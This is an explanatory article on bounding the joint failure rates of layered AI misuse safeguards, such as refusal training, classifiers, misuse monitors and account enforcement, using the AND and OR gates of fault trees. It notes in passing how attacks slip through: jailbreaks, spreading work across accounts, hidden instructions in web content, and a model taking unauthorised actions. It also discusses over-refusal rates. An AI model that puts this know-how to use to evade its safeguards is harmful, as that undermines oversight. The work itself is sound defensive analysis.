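# Unknown dependence between safeguards at the AND gates and OR gates of AI harm trees

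## AI harm trees, their two gates and the failure rate of a safeguard

An AI harm tree is a diagram for working out how likely an AI system is to cause a harm or help someone cause it. The harm is at the top, and the events that could lead to it, such as a safeguard missing a dangerous request, are below. AND gates and OR gates connect the events and determine how they combine. The method comes from reliability engineering. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates it to 1961, when engineers used it to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system. The arithmetic is easy if the events are independent. Usually nobody knows whether the safeguards around an AI model are independent, and each gate then gives a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

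A developer adds three safeguards to a model to stop people from getting its help with something dangerous. In a test on 10,000 harmful requests, the first safeguard misses 5%, the second 10% and the third 8%. A request does harm only if all three miss it, so the developer wants to know how often that happens.

The three failure rates show how many of the 10,000 requests each safeguard missed (500, 1,000 and 800), but not which ones, so the number that got past all three could be anywhere from 0 to 500. It is 0 if the safeguards missed entirely different requests, and 500 if the second and third both missed every request that the first missed. The usual method is to multiply the rates, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004, or 4 requests in 10,000. The maximum of 500 is 125 times that estimate.

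### The two gates

A fault tree consists of events and gates. Basic events are those the tree does not trace back further, and the top event is the failure of the whole system. In a harm tree, the top event is the harm, such as a novice obtaining usable help with a biological weapon. A harm tree can also be an event tree, which some analysts prefer and which starts from an initiating event and branches forward to its possible consequences.

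The output of an **AND gate** occurs only if all its inputs occur. For example, an AI system answers a dangerous request only if every safeguard misses the request. Engineers call such a structure redundant. The output of an **OR gate** occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. For example, an AI system seriously damages a computer network if a malicious user directs it to, or if it attacks the network without anyone's instruction.

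Two failures are **independent** if knowing that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In the example, the second safeguard would miss 10% of all the harmful requests and also 10% of the 500 that the first one missed. Jahanian gives the general rule for an AND gate, which shows where the assumption comes in:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A)

Here Pr(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. An analyst can replace it with Pr(B) only if A and B are independent. Suppose the three safeguards still have individual failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, but the second misses 60% of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what the first two missed. Then all three fail on 5% × 60% × 50% = 1.5% of requests, which is 150 requests rather than the 4 found by multiplying their individual failure rates.

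**Unknown dependence** means making no assumption about how the safeguards' misses overlap. An analyst is in that position when three teams have each reported a miss rate and nobody has recorded which requests each safeguard missed. Independence is a strong assumption, and not knowing of a connection between the safeguards doesn't justify it. It sets the number of requests that all three miss at 4, when that number could be anywhere from 0 to 500.

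In the worked example in Jahanian's paper, either of two identical valves is enough to contain a hazard. Each is out of order with a probability of about 0.66%, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.0043% for both at once. This joint failure accounts for roughly 95% of the failure probability of the whole tree, so nearly the entire result depends on the assumption that two identical valves with the same test interval fail independently.

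### In a row, but not in series

A request to a chatbot typically meets its safeguards one after another: a classifier checks the input, the model may refuse, and a second classifier checks the output. Any one of them can stop the request, so harm requires all of them to fail, and their failures combine at an AND gate. It is natural to call this arrangement a series, but the term is confusing because in reliability engineering a series system is one that any single failure brings down, so its failures combine at an OR gate.

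The gate depends on whether the success of one layer (one safeguard in a stack) is enough to prevent the failure. The physical order of the layers doesn't matter, and the same layers can meet at both gates, depending on the failure in question. Any layer can mistakenly block a legitimate request, say from a virologist, so false refusals meet at an OR gate, while the same layers' misses meet at an AND gate. Adding a layer can only reduce the stack's misses and only increase its false refusals.

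### The layers of one stack in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a stack of safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

| Layer | What it does | How harm gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A jailbreak, or a harmless-looking wording, draws an answer |
| Activation classifiers | Watch the model's internal activations as it writes, and pause the output for a check | The activations look ordinary, or the check clears the content |
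| Misuse monitor | A fast classifier picks out sensitive topics; a slower reasoning model judges them and blocks | Either stage lets the content pass |
| Account enforcement | Reviews, restricts or bans accounts that cross a risk threshold | The user stays below the threshold or spreads the work over several accounts |
| Trusted access | Reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users | Vetting admits the wrong person, or an attacker takes over a vetted account |

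The misuse monitor has a small tree of its own. Its reasoning model receives only the messages that the fast classifier flags, so a miss by either stage lets a harmful message through. The two stages' misses are therefore inputs to an OR gate, while the monitor as a whole is one input to the AND gate above it. If the classifier passes 3% of harmful messages and the reasoning model wrongly clears another 5%, the monitor misses 8%. False refusals involve an AND gate within the monitor, because it blocks the virologist only if both stages err.

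The layers of such a stack may not be independent. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one reason for shared blind spots, but it does not show how often the layers miss the same request. Other parts of the design make the layers more likely to fail together. Vetted users get a more permissive configuration for some dual-use work, so an attacker who takes over a vetted account has beaten one layer and faces looser versions of others. The model also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as risky, so if that assessment misses a malicious account, the model refuses a narrower range of that account's requests.

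A second source of dependence is training safeguards on the same jailbreaks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks every day to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers. This surely lowers each layer's miss rate, but a jailbreak nobody has found yet is missing from the training data of every layer.

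### Steps, pathways and repeated attempts

AND gates also join the steps of an attack. OpenAI says that it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because someone building a biological weapon would probably need tailored help with several steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also breaks cyberattacks into steps, and it leaves out any step the attacker could skip, because an AND gate is correct only if every step is necessary. The inputs here are the attacker's successes, but the gate works the same way and has the same problem with dependence. A group skilled enough to get into a network is more likely than the average group to be able to move around inside it, so multiplying the average success rates of the steps would underestimate how often the whole attack succeeds.

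OR gates appear wherever harm can happen in more than one way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards that preceded the release, names two pathways to severe cyber harm: a malicious person uses the model, or the model takes an unauthorised action. Blocking the first pathway completely would leave the second open.

Repeated attempts are another OR gate, since an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reports that for Astra, the testing company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that hidden instructions in web pages, files and other outside content would hijack the model when the attacker has 15 attempts per scenario. (For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 27.0%.) The 15-attempt figure is compatible with different success rates for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the single-attempt rate would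 be about 0.6%. If some scenarios always yielded to the first attempt and the rest never yielded, it would be 8.5%.

The tests also show the effect of the OR gate for false refusals. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. It is not possible to tell from these totals which layer caused each refusal. OpenAI concedes that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

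### A failure rate belongs to a set of cases

Reliability engineers often express a failure rate as failures per hour. For a safeguard, it is more useful to define the failure rate as the probability that the safeguard fails on one case drawn from a stated set of cases. For a safeguard against misuse, this is its miss rate. A failure rate cannot be used in a tree unless the set of cases is stated.

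A report of a safeguard's failure rate should first state which requests were tested. On OpenAI's own test set of severe biology requests, the Astra model without the other safeguard layers responded safely 99.8% of the time. On the company's dual-use set, it did so 97.0% of the time. SecureBio's 82.9% was measured with safeguards switched on. These results can't be compared to find the effect of the safeguards, because SecureBio and OpenAI used different requests and different grading. A direct comparison would absurdly imply that the safeguards raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 17.1%. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers short of a refusal vary considerably in risk.

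The choice of requests can also favour one system over another. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card warns that automated attackers wrote its own fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score poorly on it. In the extreme case, where a set contains only prompts that beat layer A, layer A's miss rate is 100% and layer B's is the conditional rate Pr(B | A), which can be far from B's miss rate on harmful requests in general.

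Logs from a live system produce the same effect. In the stack that Clymer and colleagues describe, the input classifier rejects requests before the assistant receives them, so the assistant's logs cover only requests that the classifier missed. The assistant's failure rate in those logs is therefore conditional on the classifier having failed, and multiplying it by the classifier's miss rate gives the correct joint rate without assuming independence. Multiplying two rates from separate tests on the full set of requests does require that assumption.

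A safeguard's failure rate also depends on the adversary. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop someone who works on it for a month, so Clymer and colleagues do not use a single rate. They plot the number of requests each member of a red team (people whom the developer pays to break its safeguards) gets fulfilled against the hours spent. They require the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for. A separate test measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds that time to the red team's hours so that both results are on one scale.

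Finally, a failure rate needs a unit of exposure, such as one request, one conversation, one account or one year of attacks. Murray and colleagues keep these units separate by estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker and the chance that an attempt succeeds separately. The units are easy to confuse when the safeguard is account enforcement. If every malicious account intends to send 20 harmful requests, and enforcement bans each account just as it sends its tenth, the miss rate is 0% per account but 45% per request, because nine of the 20 requests get through. Both figures are correct, but only the per-request rate can be combined with the miss rate of a classifier that judges single requests.

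In the running example, then, the 5%, 10% and 8% all refer to the same 10,000 requests, from the same kind of user, counted one request at a time. Even an analyst who assumes nothing about dependence needs rates that refer to the same requests. On the set where the 5% was measured, at most 5% of requests can get past all three safeguards, because the first stops the other 95%. That limit may not hold on a different set. Suppose the 5% came from plainly worded requests, the 10% from jailbreak prompts and the 8% from ordinary traffic. If the first safeguard misses 60% of jailbreak prompts and the third misses 70%, all three together could miss as many as 10% of them, twice the 5% limit.

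## When every layer must fail: the limits of an AND gate

If harm requires every layer of a stack to fail, the joint failure rate (the probability that all the layers fail on the same case) can't be higher than the lowest failure rate in the stack. It can be as low as zero, unless the layers are very poor. For n layers with failure rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ on the same set of cases:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all n layers fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

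These are the gate's **Fréchet limits**. In the running example the rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 0.23, and 0.23 − 2 is negative, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 5%.

George Boole gave these limits in 1854, long before fault trees existed, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. He called them the "major" and "minor" limits of a conjunction. Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. Theodore Hailperin's 1986 book *Boole's Logic and Probability* covers the harder problem of expressions that join many events by both AND and OR.

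### Proof of both limits

The strongest layer's failure rate is the upper limit on the whole stack's failure rate, because any request that gets past every layer must get past the strongest one.

For the lower limit, it is easier to count the requests that the layers stop. Layer 1 stops a share 1 − p₁ of them, layer 2 stops 1 − p₂, and so on. The stack stops the most requests if no two layers ever stop the same one, and its share is then the sum of these terms, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). At least the remainder gets through:

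1 − [n − (p₁ + … + pₙ)] = p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

If this number is negative, the layers could between them stop everything, and the lower limit is 0.

Neither argument requires any assumption about how the layers' failures depend on each other. The limits therefore hold whether the layers share a base model, a training set or a design team, or have nothing in common.

### Both limits can occur

Both limits can occur, which makes them more useful than limits the true value could never approach. In a set of 1,000 harmful requests, numbered 1 to 1,000, failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% mean that the three layers miss 50, 100 and 80 requests. The rates don't determine which requests each layer misses.

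| Arrangement | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Third layer misses | Requests that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1–50 | 51–150 | 151–230 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping | 1–50 | 31–130 | 31–110 | 20 |
| Nested | 1–50 | 1–100 | 1–80 | 50 |

The disjoint arrangement gives the lower limit, and the nested one gives the upper limit. Sliding the blocks from one arrangement to the other gives every whole number of requests from 0 to 50.

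A developer who has only the three failure rates can't tell these arrangements apart. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents built from several components, proves the general result and concludes that, because both limits can occur, nobody can tighten either without further information. The developer needs information about which requests the layers miss together, which more precise measurements of the three rates would not provide.

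### The strongest layer sets the upper limit

Suppose the developer adds a fourth safeguard, which misses 30% of the requests. The upper limit stays at 5%, because the 300 requests that the new layer misses could include all 50 that might already get past the other three. A hundred more safeguards of the same quality would also leave it at 5%. Multiplying the miss rates would instead cut the estimate by 70% with each new layer.

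Improving an existing layer works in a similar way. If the developer halves the second layer's failure rate, from 10% to 5%, the product halves but the upper limit stays the same. Halving the first layer's rate lowers the limit to 2.5%. Halving the third layer's rate, from 8% to 4%, lowers the limit to 4%, because the third layer is now the strongest.

A weak layer may still be worth having. If the fourth safeguard catches the 50 requests that get past the other three, the joint failure rate drops from 5% to 0, even though the new layer misses 300 other requests. But its 30% failure rate doesn't show whether it catches those 50. From the failure rates alone, a developer can promise only that the joint failure rate won't exceed the upper limit, and the layer may reduce failures by much more than that limit shows.

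Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that has a 1% chance of failing with a stack of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

The Fréchet limits for this stack are 0 and 10%, so Dung and Mai's case of perfect correlation is the upper limit. Without evidence about dependence, the single 1% technique has a guarantee ten times better than the stack's. Adding an eleventh technique at 10% wouldn't lower the stack's upper limit.

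Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways such techniques could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not measure any joint failure rates. They recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over techniques that fail less often. This is sensible advice for lowering the actual joint failure rate, but it would not lower the upper limit until somebody measured the difference in failure conditions, because the limit is calculated without relying on diversity that is only presumed.

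### A correlation formula that exceeds the limit

An analyst who finds independence too optimistic may want a formula that moves gradually from independent failures to complete overlap. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposal for a seven-layer defence of government chatbots, uses one for an attack that escalates over many turns of conversation. Four of the layers face this attack. Patil estimates that it gets past a semantic firewall, which judges the intent of messages, 30% of the time. The other estimates are 15% for a layer that tracks the state of the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. Their product is 0.045%. To allow for correlated failures, Patil then interpolates:

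P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1−ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

The correlation factor ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. "Worst layer" most naturally means the layer with the highest failure rate, which is the firewall at 30%. On this reading, the formula gives a failure rate above 5% once ρ exceeds about 0.72, and 30% at ρ = 1, although a stack with these four failure rates can fail at most 5% of the time.

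Complete correlation reduces a stack to its best layer, not its worst. When the failures overlap as much as possible, every attack that gets past the reviewers also gets past the firewall, but the reviewers still stop the other 95%. The formula should therefore move towards the lowest failure rate in the stack. As written, it would stay within the limit if "worst layer" meant the 5% layer, but that layer is the best of the four.

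Patil's reported values don't match the formula on either reading. For ρ = 0.7, the reported joint rate is 8.2%, which is above the limit, while the formula gives 4.3% with the firewall's rate and 1.2% with the reviewers'. For ρ = 0.5, the reported rate is 3.5%, but the formula gives at most 2.1%, even if the worst layer misses everything. Patil describes the formula as a heuristic and says the estimates need empirical validation.

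This error is on the cautious side, since it makes the stack look worse than its stated rates allow. The 5% itself is more worrying. Patil justifies it on the grounds that human reviewers catch most *flagged* cases, but an attack that no automated layer flags may never reach a reviewer. If the 5% refers only to flagged attacks, it is not the reviewers' failure rate for all attacks and belongs in neither the product nor the limit. The upper limit would then be 15%, the lowest remaining rate.

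Any correlation factor that runs all the way to 1 also has a problem, because perfect correlation in the usual statistical sense means that two layers fail on exactly the same requests. That is impossible if one layer misses 30% of requests and the other misses 5%. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) calculate that the correlation between two events with probabilities of 30% and 20% can range from −0.327 to 0.763. The same calculation for CivicShield's firewall and human reviewers gives a maximum of about 0.35.

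The standard formula for two events with correlation ρ is:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A)Pr(B) + ρ√[Pr(A)(1 − Pr(A)) × Pr(B)(1 − Pr(B))]

The formula is exact for any correlation that can occur, but it gives impossible results for the others. With probabilities of 30% and 20%, ρ = −1 gives −12.3%, and ρ = 1 gives 24.3%, which is above the limit of 20%. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues solve this by replacing any result outside the Fréchet limits with the nearer limit. An analyst needs this check when guessing a correlation but not when measuring it on real requests, because an impossible correlation can't occur in the data.

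### When the lower limit is above zero

The lower limit is positive only if the failure rates of the n layers add up to more than n − 1, which is the same as saying that the shares of requests the layers catch add up to less than 100%. In that case, some requests get past every layer even if no two layers catch the same request.

For example, if three layers each miss 90% of requests, each catches 10%. Together they catch 10% if they all catch the same requests, and 30% if each catches different ones. The joint failure rate, the share of requests that all three miss, is therefore between 70% and 90%.

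If we don't know how the layers' failures depend on each other, we can rule out a joint failure rate of zero only when the average failure rate of the n layers exceeds 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 50% for two layers and rises to 67% for three, 75% for four and 80% for five.

Layers can fail this often on a test set that doesn't suit them. Patil ran a simplified simulation of CivicShield on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts. A filter for known attack patterns missed all 100, the semantic firewall missed 53 and the anomaly detector missed 98. These failure rates alone put the joint failure rate between 51% and 53%. It was 53%, the upper limit, because the two requests that the anomaly detector flagged were among the 47 that the firewall caught.

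The lower limit is more often useful when the inputs of the AND gate are successes, as when a system works only if all its parts work. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on the safe deployment of AI agents, a caregiver robot has three layers that meet their specifications with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The probability that all three do so is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77% and at most 90%, whatever the dependence between them.

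This guarantee soon disappears with more components or weaker ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an example of four components that each work 75% of the time, where the lower limit is exactly zero. It describes the result of the assumption-free approach as "a number that is right and useless", then raises the lower limit by measuring how the components behave when they run together.

That verdict is fair for a chain of successes, where a developer wants the lower limit because it guarantees how often the system works. For safeguards, the developer needs the upper limit on how often the whole stack fails, and a single good layer is enough to make that limit low.

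### The limits as a rule for safety frameworks

Some recent proposals for controlling AI systems use the upper limit as their default. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for layered controls on high-impact generative AI, states it as Proposition 3. Suppose that detector j misses a catastrophic event with probability at most εⱼ, and that the system fails only if every detector misses. The probability of a joint miss is then at most the smallest ε. The proposition uses the product of the ε's instead only if the misses are mutually independent. Its one-line proof is the subset argument above.

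The proposition needs only an upper bound on each layer's failure rate, so it can be used when the exact rates are uncertain. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. He also gives a formula for failures with a shared cause, and wants developers to use red-team exercises to estimate the correlation between pairs of detectors.

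Such an estimate can lower the upper limit for a whole stack. In the running example, the first and third layers miss 5% and 8%. If tests put the correlation between their misses at 0.3, the two-event formula gives a joint failure rate of about 2.2%. A request that gets past all three layers must get past these two, so 2.2% is also an upper limit for the full stack, less than half of the original 5%. This limit holds however the second layer's misses overlap with the others.

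*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires developers to use the limits for any two controls that might fail together "unless independence is demonstrated". In its example, one control fails with a probability of 10% and the other with a probability of 20%, so the probability that both fail is between 0 and 10%. Before multiplying the two probabilities instead, a developer must show evidence of independence, such as separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure. For controls on severe harms, Srivastava also asks for a test with both controls degraded before anyone stops treating them as possibly correlated.

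The burden of proof is in the right place. But using separate code and vendors removes only some causes of shared failure, as does OpenAI's separate training of refusals and classifiers. Counting how often the safeguards miss the same requests gives more direct evidence of whether they fail together.

Such a count needs a large test. Srivastava calculates that, with 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 support a rate below 0.1%. By the same method, a developer would need about 7,500 requests with no joint misses to support a rate below 0.04%, the figure that multiplication gives in the running example. Three independent layers with the example's miss rates would let through three of the 7,500 on average, so they would usually fail this test. Showing that the 0.04% figure is right would take even more requests.

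R-BED is a specification that nobody has yet validated in practice, and Srivastava acknowledges that the Fréchet limits are wide. A developer who follows the rule will often have to report an interval too wide to settle whether to deploy.

### Is a joint failure rate of zero realistic?

The disjoint arrangement looks contrived. Some requests are harder than others for any safeguard, perhaps because they are in a rare language or have a plausible medical purpose, so a request that fools one layer is more likely than average to fool the next. An interval that starts at zero therefore seems to include cases that would never happen.

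*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps of an AI agent each fail with a probability of 5%. If the steps were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time, but with the correlation that the paper reports, the figure is about 1.67%. The paper notes that this kind of dependence is harmful in a redundant system, which fails only if all its components fail. One pair of steps doesn't establish a general pattern, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the objection.

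If the objection is correct and layers fail together at least as often as independent layers would, the lower limit rises from zero to the product of the failure rates. In the running example, the interval changes from 0–5% to 0.04–5%, narrowing by less than a hundredth. The upper limit stays the same because the assumption still allows the nested arrangement, in which the weaker layers miss everything that the strongest one misses.

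With two layers, a correlation of zero or more is enough to make the product of their miss rates the lower limit. With more than two, positive correlation between every pair is not enough. For example, three layers could each miss 500 of 1,000 requests. Any two could share 260 misses, slightly more than the 250 expected under independence, while all three share only 40, compared with the 125 expected. (Of the other 960 requests, 660 would be missed by exactly two layers, 60 by exactly one, and 240 by none.) *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* gives the same warning about pairwise checks and relies on association, a stricter condition that concerns all the layers at once.

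The objection may also be wrong for some stacks. A developer can train a classifier specifically on jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals. If the training works, the classifier will do better on those requests than on harmful requests in general, and the joint failure rate could fall below the product. Zero should therefore remain the lower limit until there is evidence about the particular stack. The choice of lower limit makes no difference to a developer who must keep the joint failure rate below 1%, because the intervals 0 to 5% and 0.04% to 5% both include rates above and below 1%.

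## When one failure is enough: the limits of an OR gate

At an OR gate, the output is at least as likely as the likeliest input, and at most as likely as the sum of all the inputs. For n inputs with failure rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ on the same set of cases, the Fréchet limits are:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≤ Pr(at least one input fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The upper limit includes a 1 because the rates can add up to more than 100%, and a probability can't.

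Suppose the three safeguards in the running example falsely refuse 5%, 10% and 8% of legitimate requests. (These are also their miss rates, which makes the two gates easy to compare. In a real stack the two sets of rates would differ.) The whole stack then falsely refuses between 10% and 23% of legitimate requests. If the layers made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 21.3%.

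### Proof, and arrangements that give each limit

The stack blocks everything that its second layer blocks, so it blocks at least 10% of legitimate requests. Every other layer's failure rate also sets a lower limit, but the highest rate gives the most informative one.

Per 1,000 legitimate requests, the three layers make 50 + 100 + 80 = 230 mistaken blocks. Each request that the stack blocks accounts for at least one of these, so the upper limit is 230 blocked requests.

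*Bounds for the probability of a union* (Platz, 1982), a survey for a Nordic reactor safety project, calls these limits "bounds of degree one" because they use only the probabilities of single events. No tighter limits are possible from that information, and the three arrangements from the AND gate show why. The table gives the number of requests, out of 1,000, on which all three layers fail and the number on which at least one fails.

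| Arrangement | First, second and third layer fail on | All three fail (AND) | At least one fails (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1–50, 51–150, 151–230 | 0 | 230 |
| Partly overlapping | 1–50, 31–130, 31–110 | 20 | 130 |
| Nested | 1–50, 1–100, 1–80 | 50 | 100 |

Nested failures give the highest value at the AND gate and the lowest at the OR gate, and disjoint failures do the opposite. A developer can therefore reduce the stack's misses by training the layers to have different blind spots. But if the layers also make different mistakes on legitimate requests, the stack refuses more of those requests.

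When the rates add up to more than 100%, some failures must overlap, but together they can still cover all 1,000 requests. This happens if each layer's failures start where the previous layer's end, returning to request 1 after request 1,000. At least one layer then fails on every request, so the upper limit of 1 can also occur.

### At most n times the lower limit

None of the n rates is higher than the highest one, so their sum is at most n times the highest rate:

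upper limit ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ n × max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = n × lower limit

The upper limit is n times the lower limit when all n rates are equal, above zero, and add up to no more than 100%. For example, three layers that each block 8% of legitimate requests together block between 8% and 24% of them.

At an OR gate with up to ten inputs, an analyst who knows nothing about dependence still knows the probability to within a factor of ten, which is often enough for a first estimate of a risk. This isn't true of an AND gate, because the lower limit on its probability is usually zero.

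Unequal rates make the interval narrower. In the running example, the upper limit is 2.3 times the lower, rather than the 3 times it would be if the rates were equal. If one rate is much higher than the others, dependence hardly matters. Suppose a harm has one pathway with a probability of 2% a year and nine with a probability of 0.02% each. The gate's interval is only 2% to 2.18%. The analyst would do better to check the 2% than to study how the pathways depend on each other.

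Improving any layer lowers the upper limit, as long as the false-block rates sum to less than 100%, but only improving the layer with the highest rate lowers the lower limit. Halving the first layer's rate, from 5% to 2.5%, changes the interval from 10–23% to 10–20.5%. Halving the second layer's rate instead, from 10% to 5%, changes the interval to 8–18%.

A developer who wants to turn away at most 5% of legitimate requests can use the lower limit to rule a stack out and the upper limit to confirm that it meets the target. The lower limit rules out the stack in the example, because the second layer alone blocks 10%. To be sure of meeting the target, the developer can divide the 5% among the layers, for example as 1%, 2% and 2%. If no layer exceeds its share, the stack blocks at most 5%, whatever the dependence between the layers.

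### The same limit as a guarantee of reliability

For the caregiver robot in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the AND gate for the layers' successes gave a guaranteed reliability of 77%. The OR gate for their failures leads to the same figure. The layers' illustrative failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 23%, so one or more layers fail in at most 23% of runs and all three succeed in at least 77%.

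Platz uses this step in general form. If the probability that an event does *not* happen lies between L and U, the probability that it does happen lies between 1 − U and 1 − L. He derives the AND limits from the OR limits in this way, so one proof covers both gates. The robot's value under independence converts the same way, from a 21.3% chance of at least one failure to a 78.7% chance of none.

Counting failures also explains a result in the paper about weak layers. The robot's middle layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings. In the paper's example, failing sensors reduce this layer's reliability from 90% to 75%, which lowers the guarantee from 77% to 62%. Raising the other two layers to 99% brings the guarantee back only to 73%. The middle layer now fails 25% of the time, which is more than the original failure rates of all three layers combined. Even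 if the other two layers were perfect, the guarantee would be only 75%.

### Using how often pairs of layers fail together

A developer who has measured how often each pair of layers fails together can narrow the interval. The robot paper proposes adding all three pairwise rates to the 77%. With an assumed rate of 2% for each pair, this gives a guarantee of 83%.

That guarantee is too high, because a guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the exact value. Under the same assumptions, with all three layers failing together in 0.4% of runs, the paper calculates an exact reliability of 82.6%.

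The formula wrongly leaves out runs in which all three layers fail. Adding the failure rates counts each such run three times, but subtracting the pairwise rates also removes it three times, because the run belongs to all three pairs.

Platz's survey includes a method by Hunter that avoids this. It represents each layer as a point and joins pairs of points with lines, so that all n layers are connected by n − 1 lines with no loop. It then subtracts only the pairwise rates on those lines from the sum of the layers' failure rates. If k layers fail in a run, the sum counts that run k times. At most k − 1 lines can join those k layers without forming a loop, so the run still counts at least once after the subtraction. The best choice of lines gives the largest total to subtract.

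For the robot, this means subtracting two of the three pairwise rates, which lowers the upper limit on failure from 23% to 19% and raises the guaranteed reliability from 77% to 81%. The paper's 83% is the *highest* reliability possible with these rates, which the robot reaches if the three layers never all fail together. Its reliability is lowest, at 81%, if all three pairs of layers fail in the same 2% of runs. The pairwise rates still narrow the possible range of reliability from 77–90% to 81–83%.

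Knowing that each pair of layers fails independently helps much less. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the upper limit for this case, where three or more layers together may still be dependent. The limit is the sum of the rates minus the product of the highest rate and the sum of the others, capped at 1. For the false refusals, it is 0.23 − 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.08) = 21.7%, compared with 23% under unknown dependence. The paper also proves that the limit under unknown dependence is never more than 4/3 of the limit under pairwise independence. The ratio reaches 4/3 for two events with probabilities of 50%, where the upper limit is 100% under unknown dependence and 75% if the events are independent.

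Positive dependence also lowers the upper limit. Some legitimate requests look dangerous to any safeguard, such as a virologist's question about transmissibility, so the layers may well tend to block the same ones. If their mistakes are associated (the strict form of positive dependence mentioned for the AND gate), the upper limit is the value under independence, by a result of Esary and Proschan that Platz includes. The interval for false refusals then becomes 10% to 21.3%.

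### Requiring two layers to agree

A developer who finds 23% too high could require at least two of the three layers to flag a request before blocking it. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives the limits for all rules of the form "at least k out of n", including this one (k = 2), the OR gate (k = 1) and the AND gate (k = n).

If blocking a request takes flags from at least two of the three layers, the stack wrongly blocks at most 115 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, or 11.5%, because the layers wrongly flag those requests 230 times in total and each block requires at least two flags. The stack would reach this limit if the first and second layers flagged the same 35 requests, the first and third another 15, and the second and third another 65, which accounts for the layers' 50, 100 and 80 flags.

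Halving the sum gives too high an upper limit if one layer flags far more than the others. With rates of 5%, 8% and 40%, half the sum is 26.5%, but no other layer flags most of the cases that the third layer flags. Every block needs a flag from at least one of the first two layers, so the upper limit is 5% + 8% = 13%. Salako's general formula finds how many layers dominate in this way and leaves them out of the sum.

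The voting rule also affects misses, because a harmful request now gets through if any two layers miss it. With the running example's rates for both kinds of error, the intervals are:

| The stack blocks a request if | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one layer flags it | 10–23% | 0–5% |
| At least two layers flag it | 0–11.5% | 0–11.5% |
| All three layers flag it | 0–5% | 10–23% |

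Requiring two flags halves the upper limit on false refusals and more than doubles the upper limit on misses. For a safeguard against biological weapons, that would usually be a bad trade, because one missed request may do far more damage than many false refusals. The same trade could be reasonable for a spam filter.

### A factor of four that certifies nothing

The interval can be useless even though its upper limit is no more than n times the lower one. Suppose that a system needs four components and each fails 25% of the time. The probability that at least one fails is between 25% and 100%, so the system might never work.

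If four components each fail in 250 of 1,000 runs, and no two fail in the same run, their failures cover all 1,000 runs and the system can never work. This is the zero guarantee in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, stated in terms of failures. The paper proves that the guarantee is zero whenever m components have an average reliability of at most 1 − 1/m, which means that their failure rates add up to at least 100%. If the failures were independent, the four-component system would fail 68.4% of the time.

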